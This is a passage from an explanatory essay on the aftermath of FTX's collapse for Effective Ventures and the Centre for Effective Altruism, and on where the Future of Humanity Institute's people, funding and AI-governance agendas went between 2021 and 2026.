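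The board consulted its major donors before selling the house, which shows how much influence they had over the group's venues. Effective Ventures could legally have kept the house, but without the donors' support it would have had to find another way to pay the running costs.

### FTX's money

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, although Ough dates the collapse to October. Two trustees of the British charity, which received some of FTX's money, also had positions in Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. Nick Beckstead, who had handled grants to FHI and GPI as an Open Philanthropy officer, was chief executive of the FTX Foundation. Will MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund, which paid for longtermist projects.

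The British charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates when the exchange failed, according to *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. The charity later returned $4,246,503 to the FTX estate, which was collecting money for the exchange's customers and other creditors. The two charities together returned $26.8 million, everything they had received, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of their announcement.

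Some reports confused these figures. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* gives $26.8 million as the amount the British charity received. If the settlements covered all the money received, about $22.5 million of that went to the American charity.

Effective Ventures had counted on millions more from FTX over the following years, and in 2022 some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had pledged but not yet paid. Because that money never arrived, the projects had in effect used general funds that nobody had allocated to them. Robinson calls this a clear mistake and does not blame it on FTX's fraud, since an honest donor can also change its mind.

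Sharing a legal identity also restricted what people could say. In November and December 2022, the charities' staff and trustees needed central approval for all public statements about FTX. Lawyers had warned that FTX's bankruptcy team could use a careless remark in a claim against Effective Ventures. Robinson suggests that MacAskill may have wanted to say more, but any legal cost would have fallen on projects that gained nothing from his speaking. The charities loosened the rule considerably in February 2023, but the people best placed to explain effective altruism's links with FTX had said little when public interest was highest.

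### Two investigations

Effective Ventures hired Mintz, an American law firm, to find out what its people had known about the fraud. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. It found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including trustees and project leaders, had known of the fraud. The legal fees for this and related work came to more than $750,000.

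The charities did not publish the full findings, partly to protect people who had spoken in confidence and partly to keep their legal privilege. The published conclusion clears the trustees of knowing about a crime but does not establish whether they were careful enough about a donor they depended on heavily. Robinson says he does not know how much effort the charity put into checking donors before the collapse. He doubts that even its new checks would have caught FTX, because detecting the fraud would probably have taken an expert financial audit.

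The British charity reported itself to the Charity Commission on 19 November 2022, and the regulator opened a statutory inquiry a month later. The inquiry found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. They had set FTX's money aside, obtained a legal defence from the National Crime Agency that allowed them to handle funds they suspected might be the proceeds of crime, and kept Beckstead and MacAskill out of discussions about the bankruptcy.

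The Commission was more critical of how the charity had operated before. It found that the two men's double roles had made it unclear whether they were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. Until October 2022, a month before the bankruptcy, trustees did not have to declare possible conflicts of interest when they joined. The charity did not regularly follow or review its financial policies as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The Commission nevertheless found no evidence of an unmanaged conflict over FTX's donations or of a trustee acting against the charity's interests.

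Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of "no wrongdoing" and quoted the Commission's remark that the charity had tried to put things right at the earliest opportunity. In the Commission's text, that remark follows a reference to weaknesses in the charity's governance. The inquiry covered only the British charity, which had received about a sixth of the money from FTX. The report is good evidence about what the British trustees did after the bankruptcy, but weaker evidence about the American charity.

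MacAskill, who had helped to found the charity and was still the movement's best-known philosopher, resigned as a trustee during the inquiry, as did Beckstead. Another trustee left after a report of sexual misconduct that predated their appointment. By the time the regulator reported, the charities had started to replace everyone who had sat on either board in November 2022, and they later finished doing so. When choosing new trustees, they gave more weight than before to experience of running organisations and less to philosophy and familiarity with effective altruism.

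### The break-up

In December 2023, after settling with the FTX estate, the charities announced that all their projects would become independent. In *EV updates*, Effective Ventures described this as a step to decentralise effective altruism and said it expected the process to take one or two years. Robinson was glad that one project's legal trouble would no longer threaten all the others.

| Project | What happened | Position in 2026 |
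|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | Left on 31 August 2024 | Its own charities in Britain and the United States, with a Canadian one planned at the time |
| EA Funds | Merged with CEA on 1 July 2025 | A department of CEA |
| Trajan House | Became part of CEA in August 2025 | CEA's Oxford office, which it shares with other organisations |
| Wytham Abbey | Sold in November 2025 | No longer owned by Effective Ventures |
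| 80,000 Hours | Left by early 2026 | Two bodies: 80,000 Hours Limited, a non-profit that runs most of its operations, and the 80,000 Hours Foundation |
| CEA | Announced its departure in January 2024 | An American charity and two British companies |

By early 2026 CEA, which by then included EA Funds, was the last project left in Effective Ventures. Its departure took much longer than planned. CEA's website still described it as an Effective Ventures project in April 2026, and by August the parent's American donation page, *Effective Ventures Foundation USA Inc*, was sending donors to the new charity. *What is CEA?* now lists CEA's own legal entities, and the two British companies both have their registered office at Trajan House. CEA replaced the old structure partly because it needed a chief executive in each country, while the new one needs only one.

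Open Philanthropy, the largest donor to FHI and GPI, paid for much of CEA's legal separation from its parent. According to its *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024), it gave $460,000 to the British charity and, at the same time, $990,000 to the American one. The total, $1.45 million, is about 7 per cent of what CEA spends in a year.

The new boards also overlap with the old network. 80,000 Hours named Anna Weldon, CEA's chief operating officer and a former Effective Ventures trustee, and Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy to one of its boards. The other board includes Susan Shi, a lawyer who was about to move from Effective Ventures to CEA, and Katie Hearsum of Longview Philanthropy. Other members had worked for the British government's AI Security Institute and for METR, which tests AI systems. These people do not take instructions from one another, but either board would probably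 be reluctant to approve a proposal that everyone at CEA and Open Philanthropy disliked.

### CEA in 2026

Robinson has run CEA since February 2024. When he was appointed, he also sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors of the AI company Anthropic. A commenter on *Zach Robinson will be CEA's next CEO* worried that this would make effective altruists more reluctant to criticise the company. Matt Hurst-Smith, previously at the donor organisation Founders Pledge, became CEA's chief operating officer in June 2026.

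CEA's board has three members, although Robinson had planned for five. The chair, Stien van der Ploeg, runs Animal Charity Evaluators, and Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla co-founded the Shrimp Welfare Project. Jacob Eliosoff is a programmer who has served on the boards of several related charities. None of them is an Oxford philosopher, a change from when MacAskill and Beckstead were trustees.

When Zach Robinson took over, CEA's board was willing to consider a different direction. *Stewardship*, which he wrote with Oscar, his then chief of staff, explains that Robinson decided against winding CEA down, breaking it up or renaming it. It describes their approach as "principles-first", meaning that CEA promotes effective altruism as a way of choosing between causes, without committing to any one of them. Existential risk is therefore only part of what its programmes support.

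CEA also wants the movement to grow, improve its reputation and rely on more donors. Zach and Oscar report in *Building sustainable momentum* that the number of people engaging with CEA's programmes rose by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025, against a target of 7.5 to 10 per cent. CEA measured this growth itself, and part of it made up for falls in 2023 and 2024. Its target for 2026 is 10 to 15 per cent, because it wants to spend the year preparing for faster growth from 2027.

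CEA spent $21.8 million on its operations in 2025, more than Open Philanthropy gave GPI in total. Excluding Trajan House and EA Funds, which it had just absorbed, its spending rose by only 0.4 per cent. Its core staff grew from 42 to 66, but 13 of the new staff had transferred from elsewhere in Effective Ventures. Without them, the net increase would have been 11 people, or about a quarter.

It is hard to say how much of CEA is still in Oxford, because its *Meet the team* page gives no location for most of the staff, many of whom have American degrees and careers. Trajan House hosts CEA's Oxford employees and about fifty people from other organisations. That is more people than FHI employed at its peak, though they work on a wider range of problems. Oxford lost Wytham Abbey, a place for residential meetings, but it has kept a large shared office run by a charity rather than the university.

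### What CEA still decides

CEA's most visible power is over conferences. It chooses who may attend EA Global, its main conference series, recently held in London and New York, and it supports smaller events run by local organisers. In 2025 it expanded EA Summits, a series of one-off regional meetings, from three to nine. People often find jobs, funders and research partners at such meetings, so admission and exhibition space are valuable to an organisation that wants to recruit.

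CEA has shown that it will use this power. When the funding site Manifund hired someone convicted over the FTX fraud, Robinson wrote that CEA would not give Manifund a platform at its events, such as a recruiting booth, for the foreseeable future. He added that "nobody runs EA, including CEA", and that Manifund was free to hire whom it liked. CEA could penalise Manifund for the hire but could not reverse it.

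CEA also builds and moderates the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the movement's public argument takes place. Critics of the Oxford group can post there, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh did about FHI's management, but the forum's staff can affect which arguments get attention through its design and by promoting some posts. A departing member of the team wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* that the forum would focus more narrowly on ideas, and expected CEA's strategy from 2027 to begin to cover how to work out what does the most good. GPI worked on that question, but CEA would do so without GPI's academic staff. CEA has not yet announced such a plan.

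Grantmaking is CEA's newest power, since EA Funds was a separate project until 2025. It does not yet give CEA much influence over existential risk. The fund that did best in 2025 was for animal welfare and raised $9.9 million, while the one for the long-term future was in "maintenance mode" until CEA could find someone to run it. CEA planned to relaunch that fund under another name, and the result is probably its Transformative AI Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risks. In 2026 EA Funds also took over the grants that pay organisers of local groups, which another CEA team had managed.

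CEA supports hundreds of student and city groups, and gives extra help to those at a few leading universities, including Stanford. These groups matter to a field short of researchers because they reach people before they choose a career. However, CEA no longer provides most of the support for the student groups closest to existential risk. According to a forum user's post that appears on ChristianKleineidam's page, Kairos, an organisation that began inside CEA, now supports most university groups on AI safety.

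CEA also has influence through its community health team, which receives complaints about people in the movement. Effective Ventures consulted the team when vetting its own trustees, so the team's opinion could affect who governed other organisations. CEA has not always handled complaints involving its own staff well. Robinson has publicly apologised to a colleague because CEA did not investigate promptly after an employee included inappropriate material about her sexual assault in a complaint to human resources.

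### New owners or new paperwork

The break-up arguably changed little except the legal form. Robinson led the American charity before he led CEA. CEA's head of finance had the same job at Effective Ventures, and a former general counsel of the American charity is now chief of staff for CEA's operations. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the separation. CEA has also gained powers by taking over EA Funds and Trajan House, which used to be separate from it, so one organisation now handles conference places, desks in Trajan House and grants from EA Funds.

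But the people with final authority did change. Nobody who sat on the boards in November 2022 still does, and the new organisations have their own trustees, who can refuse a donor, sue, borrow or speak in public without asking the other organisations. Kairos has taken over a whole area of recruitment from CEA. 80,000 Hours has also changed its strategy, leaving a gap in career advice for people who haven't settled on a cause, which a single management could have filled by reassigning the work. Robinson said that CEA was not the right place for such advice but that he hoped other organisations would provide it.

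However, the projects may have had this independence before they became separate legal bodies. If the Effective Ventures trustees were too busy to direct them, 80,000 Hours already made most of its own choices, and the break-up mainly protected it from other people's lawsuits. The value of independence to each organisation will depend on whether it can find other funding when it disagrees with its largest donor.

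CEA considers "overdependence on a single funder" a risk to the movement and gives this as a reason for expanding EA Funds. The animal welfare fund has shown that it can raise money from other donors, bringing in nearly as much in 2025 as in the previous three years combined. The existential risk fund had no full-time head in 2025, so it has had little time to show that it can do so too.

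## Where the people, money and research agendas went, 2021–2026

FHI's largest team left Oxford University in 2021, three years before the institute closed. The Governance of AI Program, which Allan Dafoe had set up in 2017, became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and kept its staff, research questions and reputation. Only its host changed, so the move shows how much of FHI's influence over the field depended on the university.

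### The governance centre outside the university

The centre had its new name, the Centre for the Governance of AI, before it left FHI. Sandberg cites a May 2021 report on cryptography in which Ben Garfinkel, one of the team's first members, placed the centre inside FHI under that name. That year Dafoe and Waqar Zaidi published a study of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, looking for lessons on controlling AI. Toby Ord, who was still at FHI, wrote about the development of the atomic bomb for the centre in 2022.

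Dafoe and Sandberg also continued to write together, joining Jonas Sandbrink and two others to develop Bostrom's idea that governments should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The two organisations shared authors and subjects for at least a year after the split.

At Oxford, the team needed the philosophy faculty's agreement to hire anyone. After the split, its own directors, who were former FHI staff, could appoint a lawyer or an economist without that agreement. The team still needed a legal home, which Effective Ventures provided at first, and it still relied on donors, including Open Philanthropy, FHI's main funder.

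Dafoe later went to Google DeepMind, Garfinkel took over as director, and the centre moved its main office from Oxford to London. Sandberg calls it one of the leading institutions in its field, though he was a colleague of its founders, so his praise is not independent. He also writes that AI governance has grown in a few years from a small team based mainly at FHI into a worldwide network of think tanks and research institutes, which suggests that the centre does not dominate the field.

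If he is right, the centre could do very well and still direct a smaller share of the field than it did in 2018. For example, if a team of ten in a field of 20 people grows to 40 while the field grows to 800, the team's share falls from 50 per cent to 5.

### Fourteen people in two photographs

Accounts of FHI's alumni usually mention the ones who did well. Ough writes that dozens of them now work at the leading AI companies, in think tanks and in government agencies, but doesn't say how many went elsewhere. Two photograph captions in Sandberg's final report help fill this gap by providing a small sample of people chosen without regard to their later careers.

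One photograph shows the governance team at its launch in 2017. The caption names Tanya Singh, Ben Garfinkel, Nick Bostrom, Baobao Zhang, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung, Allan Dafoe, Roxanne Heston and Laura Pomarius. The other shows a discussion of AI safety in the Petrov room on 20 January 2018, with Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse, Shahar Avin, Jelena Luketina, Jan Leike and Garfinkel. Counting Garfinkel once, that makes 14 people.

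The table gives the latest reasonably clear position for nine of them. The dates differ, so it does not show where all nine were in 2026. The cities are those of the employers' main offices.

| Person | Position | Type | City | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Google DeepMind | AI company | London | 2025 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | AI company | San Francisco | 2024 |
| Vladimir Mikulik | Anthropic | AI company | San Francisco | 2025 |
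| Jade Leung | UK AI Security Institute | Government | London | 2025 |
| Ben Garfinkel | Centre for the Governance of AI | Nonprofit | London | 2025 |
| Baobao Zhang | Syracuse University | University | Syracuse, New York | 2025 |
| Carrick Flynn | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | University | Washington | 2022 |
| Shahar Avin | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | University | Cambridge | 2019 |
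| Nick Bostrom | Independent | None | None fixed | 2024 |

Three of the nine were at AI companies, three at universities, one in government, one at a nonprofit and one on his own. None had joined a funder. The count leaves out Singh, Heston, Pomarius, Skalse and Luketina, whose later posts are less clear. Depending on how many of these five work for AI companies, the companies employ between 3 and 8 of the 14, or 21 to 57 per cent.

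It is more informative about the university. None of the nine was at Oxford at the latest date, so even if the other five all stayed, nine of the 14, or 64 per cent, had gone elsewhere. By the time of the photograph, Avin worked at the Cambridge centre and Leike had moved to DeepMind. Excluding them lowers the minimum to seven of 12, or 58 per cent.

The selection has other weaknesses. Sandberg chose the pictures for a memoir and may have favoured people he thought readers would recognise. Both photographs are about AI, so they leave out the biosecurity team and most of the philosophers. They also predate the Research Scholars Programme, which trained many of FHI's later recruits. Sandberg writes that several junior researchers were seconded to government to advise on technology policy, so a sample from 2020 might contain more people in government.

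Several of the employers already had connections to the Oxford group. Garfinkel's centre came out of FHI, and an FHI administrator had helped to found Avin's. Open Philanthropy had paid to start Flynn's employer in Washington, and FHI's *Carrick Flynn* (2022) still lists him as a research affiliate. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, had written the report on malicious uses of AI with FHI staff.

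But these connections vary in strength. A charity that a team founds to continue its own work is much closer to the team than a company whose chief executive once signed the same report. Under a loose definition, even Google DeepMind would count as part of the network, since Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's first AI conference in 2011. A better test is who could dismiss the researcher or change the subject of the work. For Leung that is the British government, for Zhang it is an American university, and for the three at companies it is their managers. Nobody from the Oxford group can do either.

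### What the senior researchers did next

FHI's five best-known senior researchers had more freedom than the junior staff to continue their old work, and most did.

Bostrom told Ough in 2024 that he was "a free man" and had had enough of academia. He had just published *Deep Utopia*, about how people might find meaning if advanced AI goes well, and expected to write shorter pieces next because he thinks powerful AI may arrive before he could finish another book. He was still meeting officials in the institute's last months. Sandberg's final report includes an early 2024 photograph of Bostrom with Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament.

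Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, stayed in Oxford but was no longer in the Faculty of Philosophy. In November 2024 Ough placed him at the Oxford Martin School, which had paid FHI's first salaries, working on AI governance. In his 2025 book, Ough instead lists Ord at Forethought, where Will MacAskill also works. Ord may have changed jobs or held both posts at once.

Anders Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a new institute in Stockholm where he seems able to work on as wide a range of subjects as he did at FHI. He has been finishing *Grand Futures*, a very long book about the physical limits on what an advanced civilisation could achieve. Eric Drexler still works on AI governance and strategy, though Ough names no employer for him. Stuart Armstrong is co-founder and chief mathematician of a start-up that is trying to build AI that is safe by design.

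None of the five joined a large AI company, while at least three of the people in the photographs did. Reputation probably explains part of the difference. A well-known author can attract a donor or a fellowship to fund whatever work interests him, whereas a researcher with one expired two-year contract usually has to take whatever job is available. The senior researchers therefore largely kept their agendas after the closure, while employers outside the Oxford group came to decide what many of the younger ones would work on.

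Ough describes FHI's researchers as scattered but adds that they "largely ended up in the same field". A researcher who leaves Oxford for a job in Stockholm and keeps studying the far future does not bring a new viewpoint into the field, although he may bring one to his new colleagues.

### Successors and would-be successors

Sandberg does not think FHI should have lasted forever. He says it usually found a neglected subject, showed that progress was possible, attracted able people and then focused on "setting it free" once it could survive elsewhere. By this standard, the governance team's departure was an ordinary success, though under bad conditions. He also thinks organisations can outlive their purpose and use up resources that newer ones need. These views may partly be a way of consoling himself, since he also says FHI could have achieved far more had it continued.

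Some of the offshoots are small and little known. Sandberg and the late Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist and FHI research associate, started the AI Objectives Institute while putting off a paper they were meant to write. The institute held a joint meeting with FHI in November 2021. Katja Grace, who had worked on FHI's surveys of AI researchers, began the project that became AI Impacts, which collects evidence and expert opinion on how AI may develop.

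Forethought is arguably FHI's closest successor in Oxford. It has employed Ord, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI research scholar who had studied space governance and institutions that might represent future generations. Ough writes that members of "the old band" had reunited there. Forethought studies the transition to superintelligent AI, a narrower range of subjects than FHI covered. It has no formal tie to the university, so it can hire when it likes but cannot offer its staff Oxford University posts or doctoral students.

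Others have wanted to rebuild FHI itself, and one proposal was for an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, California. Sandberg likes the idea of more such institutes. In conversation with Ough, he compared them to the cafés of 1920s Vienna and to Xerox PARC, the Californian laboratory that developed much of modern personal computing, though he didn't claim that FHI had reached their level.

For anyone trying to recreate FHI, its final report recommends tolerance for eccentrics, protection from routine administration, short renewable contracts and very few planning meetings. But an unnamed member of FHI warns in the same report that copying the organisation would be a "cargo cult", imitating its outward forms without whatever made them work. This person thought FHI depended on a few rare people and a particular intellectual culture.

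That comment is relevant to whether the closure spread authority. The member thinks FHI can be replicated partly because its culture has already spread, for example to the wider rationalist and effective altruist networks around LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where FHI's ideas had been popular for more than a decade. If the culture now survives mainly there, it has reached more organisations but not necessarily many people with a different outlook.

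Sandberg has also worried that FHI's shared model of the world needed more constant challenge. The same danger exists at its successors and may be worse. At FHI, Drexler could criticise Bostrom's picture of AI in the lunchroom, and a biologist or an engineer might join in. A small organisation of former colleagues who chose to work together again will probably have fewer such arguments unless it looks for critics. Alumni in government or at ordinary universities, by contrast, have to persuade managers and colleagues who may never have read Bostrom and can ignore their arguments.

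### Who writes the research agendas

AI companies now set much of the AI safety research agenda, and some FHI alumni helped shape the methods these companies use. After a period at FHI, Leike and Paul Christiano helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the main chatbots. People compare pairs of answers from an AI system. Developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the system to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

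Ough fairly counts this among the achievements of FHI's people, but Leike and Christiano developed it after leaving, using companies' computing power and engineers. Typically, then, FHI gave a young researcher time to think about a problem, and a company turned the result into common practice. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, so the people who decide what he works on are now in San Francisco.

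Tests also shape a field's agenda, because developers tend to work on what they can measure. Owain Evans of FHI and two research scholars created a test of whether AI systems answer truthfully or repeat common misconceptions. Major developers were still using it in 2025, according to Ough.

Expert surveys on AI, which Sandberg says FHI pioneered, also now continue without it. FHI ran an informal survey in 2011 and a larger one later with Vincent Müller. Grace led a third in 2017, working with FHI. Her respondents thought AI might reach human level within a few decades and gave a non-trivial probability to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and each time the respondents expected human-level AI sooner.

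Outside AI, FHI's main route into policy was writing reports with other organisations. In 2021 it co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published. The 11 authors included Ord, Leung and FHI's biosecurity specialists Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson. Britain's Paymaster General mentioned the report favourably in a speech. Ord also proposed that the government adopt the "three lines of defence" common in business, in which the people who run an activity manage its risks, a separate office supervises them, and auditors check both.

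The British government has since built its own body, the AI Security Institute, to test advanced AI systems, though a favourable mention does not prove that ministers changed their plans. The institute moves part of the agenda into the civil service, where officials can decide which dangers to test for without waiting for an academic to publish open questions, and ministers can change the priorities after an election. Leung's post at the institute links it to the Oxford group, but she answers to the government.

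Research on digital minds has drawn in people from outside FHI. Patrick Butlin and Robert Long wrote their 2023 paper on AI consciousness with, among others, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who had both built their reputations independently of FHI. Ough writes that people now take the subject more seriously than when Bostrom encouraged his staff to study it.

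Carla Cremer, the former FHI research scholar who criticised the field in 2021, told Ough that much of the institute's research was of low quality and might even have made global risk harder to understand and act on. She also argued against sorting existential risks into separate categories such as AI, disease and climate change. She would instead ask which institutions and incentives raise risk across the whole system.

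Ough illustrates the difference with factory farming. People who worry about pandemics often promote better masks and protective suits. Someone looking for deeper causes would ask why farms that help new diseases spread are profitable, and find that the farmers keep the gains while everyone shares the danger. FHI usually answered that such questions are legitimate but unlikely to give a small institute quick results.

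This answer was reasonable for an institute of 40 people, but it is weaker for a field that now has allies in governments, which can tax or regulate farms. If agenda-setting had fully dispersed, we would expect more research of the kind Cremer wants. But her own criticism is weak evidence of dispersal, because she developed it while she held a post at FHI.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an outside critic, told Ough that Bostrom's paperclip machine is an outmoded way to think about AI, since developers seem to be producing many systems instead of a single one that takes over. He added that technology might change direction again and make the old forecast look right. He also praised FHI for backing up its public prominence with research, which he thought famous commentators had done less well. He accepts the subject but disagrees about scenarios, which is probably ordinary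 academic independence in a small field.

### Who pays

Most of the philanthropic money had gone elsewhere before FHI closed. By the end of 2021, FHI had received only about 4 per cent of what Open Philanthropy had given for AI, biosecurity and other catastrophic risks. The closure therefore could not have changed where grants went very much, though it could have changed what kind of research they paid for.

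FHI's donors asked unusually little of it. Sandberg concludes from its history that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. FHI did much of its most original work on less than £400,000 a year and could not spend a large part of £13.3 million, which supports his view. A successor with a modest five-year grant might therefore do more than one with a large grant for a single project.

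The new bodies still receive money from FHI's main donor, now called Coefficient Giving. Two organisations with the same donor can disagree in public, but both may hesitate to start work that the donor considers a waste. The best measure of the governance centre's independence would be the share of its current budget that comes from Coefficient Giving. Its legal separation from Oxford does not show this share.

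Smaller donors gave more through the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2025, but its animal welfare fund did best. Its fund for the long-term future had no full-time head. This is weak evidence about total giving, because the Centre is only one charity and rich individuals often give directly. But it suggests that effective altruists who want an alternative to Coefficient Giving have found it easier to build one for animals than for humanity's long-term survival.

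The move to jobs in companies and governments is a bigger change. When an AI company pays a safety researcher from its revenue or investors' money, no philanthropist has to approve the post. Of the nine people in the photographs whose later employers are clear, three worked at companies and one in government. These jobs do make funding less dependent on a single donor.

Working at an AI company also creates a different dependence, because researchers there study the risks of a product their employer wants to sell. A philanthropist may have odd priorities but usually has no product to protect. Arguing that companies should stop building a certain kind of system is easier at a university or nonprofit, and many of those rely on philanthropists. If company safety teams grow faster than independent ones, the field can gain funders and still have fewer people free to argue this.

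### Oxford, London and the San Francisco Bay Area

People in Oxford who worked on very different risks used to meet daily. When FHI, GPI and the effective altruism charities moved into Trajan House in 2021, the planners hoped to preserve this contact by having staff and visitors from all the organisations mix at lunch, according to Sandberg. Trajan House remains open under the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Forethought is also in the city, so visitors still have people to meet. But the university no longer has an institute where they could spend years working on existential risk as doctoral students or fellows.

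London has taken over part of this role, especially for AI governance. The governance centre, the AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind all have their main offices there, and an FHI alumnus held a senior post at each. A researcher can move from a nonprofit to the government or a company without moving house, which was never possible in Oxford. London is about an hour from Oxford by train, so many of the same people can still meet. The venues seem to have relocated more than dispersed, though the new hosts include a government and a large company that the Oxford group doesn't control.

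The San Francisco Bay Area has the companies, the main donor and the team that runs LessWrong. It was already an important centre when FHI was at its height. The proposed FHI of the West would have added a place for open-ended philosophy, which the Bay Area had less of than Oxford.

Of the nine people with known posts, three worked for employers in London, two for an employer in San Francisco and none for an employer in Oxford. The sample exaggerates the contrast because it contains only people who worked on AI or supported that work. A fairer summary is that the jobs moved to London and California while the philosophers Ord, MacAskill and Hilary Greaves stayed in Oxford.

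### Spread out, moved or already elsewhere

The Future of Humanity Institute gave the most optimistic account of its own closure. In its closing statement, it described a "vibrant ecosystem" of organisations it had inspired, with more on the way, and said its alumni would continue their research in Oxford and around the world. Carrick Flynn, who had spent years struggling with the faculty's paperwork, also thought its mission had spread.

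The evidence supports the claim by FHI's people that its subjects spread. Governments test AI systems, companies employ safety researchers, and scientists with no tie to Oxford write about digital minds. FHI's people could take part of the credit for each of these, but not for all of the growth. AI became much more capable in the same years, which would have drawn attention to its risks even if FHI had never existed. Ough thinks the world would have invented AI governance anyway, but later and with fewer trained people.

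The number of new organisations is less convincing evidence, because many of them can share the same donors and staff. Émile Torres, who found Bostrom's old email, and other critics of longtermism see a connected circle of people and donors that has carried on under new names. They can point to the governance centre, which FHI's staff took out of the university largely intact, and to Forethought, where several of the old colleagues now work together. The Centre for Effective Altruism has gained powers since it left its parent charity. Among nonprofits, much of what happened was relocation.

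The critics' case is weakest for companies and governments. Alumni in senior jobs there may give the network influence, but their employers have their own interests and can overrule them. Shared history alone does not show that these employers' decisions follow the network's wishes. The critics would need evidence such as research priorities that change when the network's donors change their minds.

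Another possibility is that leadership had left Oxford before the freeze, or had never been there. This is persuasive for technical AI safety. Leike had moved to DeepMind by January 2018, when he appears in the Petrov room, and researchers at companies and American universities had written the field's best-known agenda two years earlier. Donors in California were already paying for most of the field's growth. By the time the faculty stopped FHI from hiring, it was one of several centres.

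This argument is much less persuasive for AI governance. In 2018 the research agenda, the largest team and much of the training were in Oxford, and the team left because of the faculty's restrictions. A governance programme that could have hired freely might have stayed in the university, though London and its salaries would still have been a strong draw. The freeze probably affected both where authority over AI governance went and when it moved.

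Oxford's ideas may have helped the companies take the lead. Ough suggests that Sam Altman, who praised *Superintelligence* and went on to run OpenAI, might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. This is speculation, and at least one major company didn't need the book, since DeepMind was founded four years before it came out. Bostrom told Ough that it was too early to tell whether FHI had been good for the world, and compared the question to asking the same of the French Revolution.
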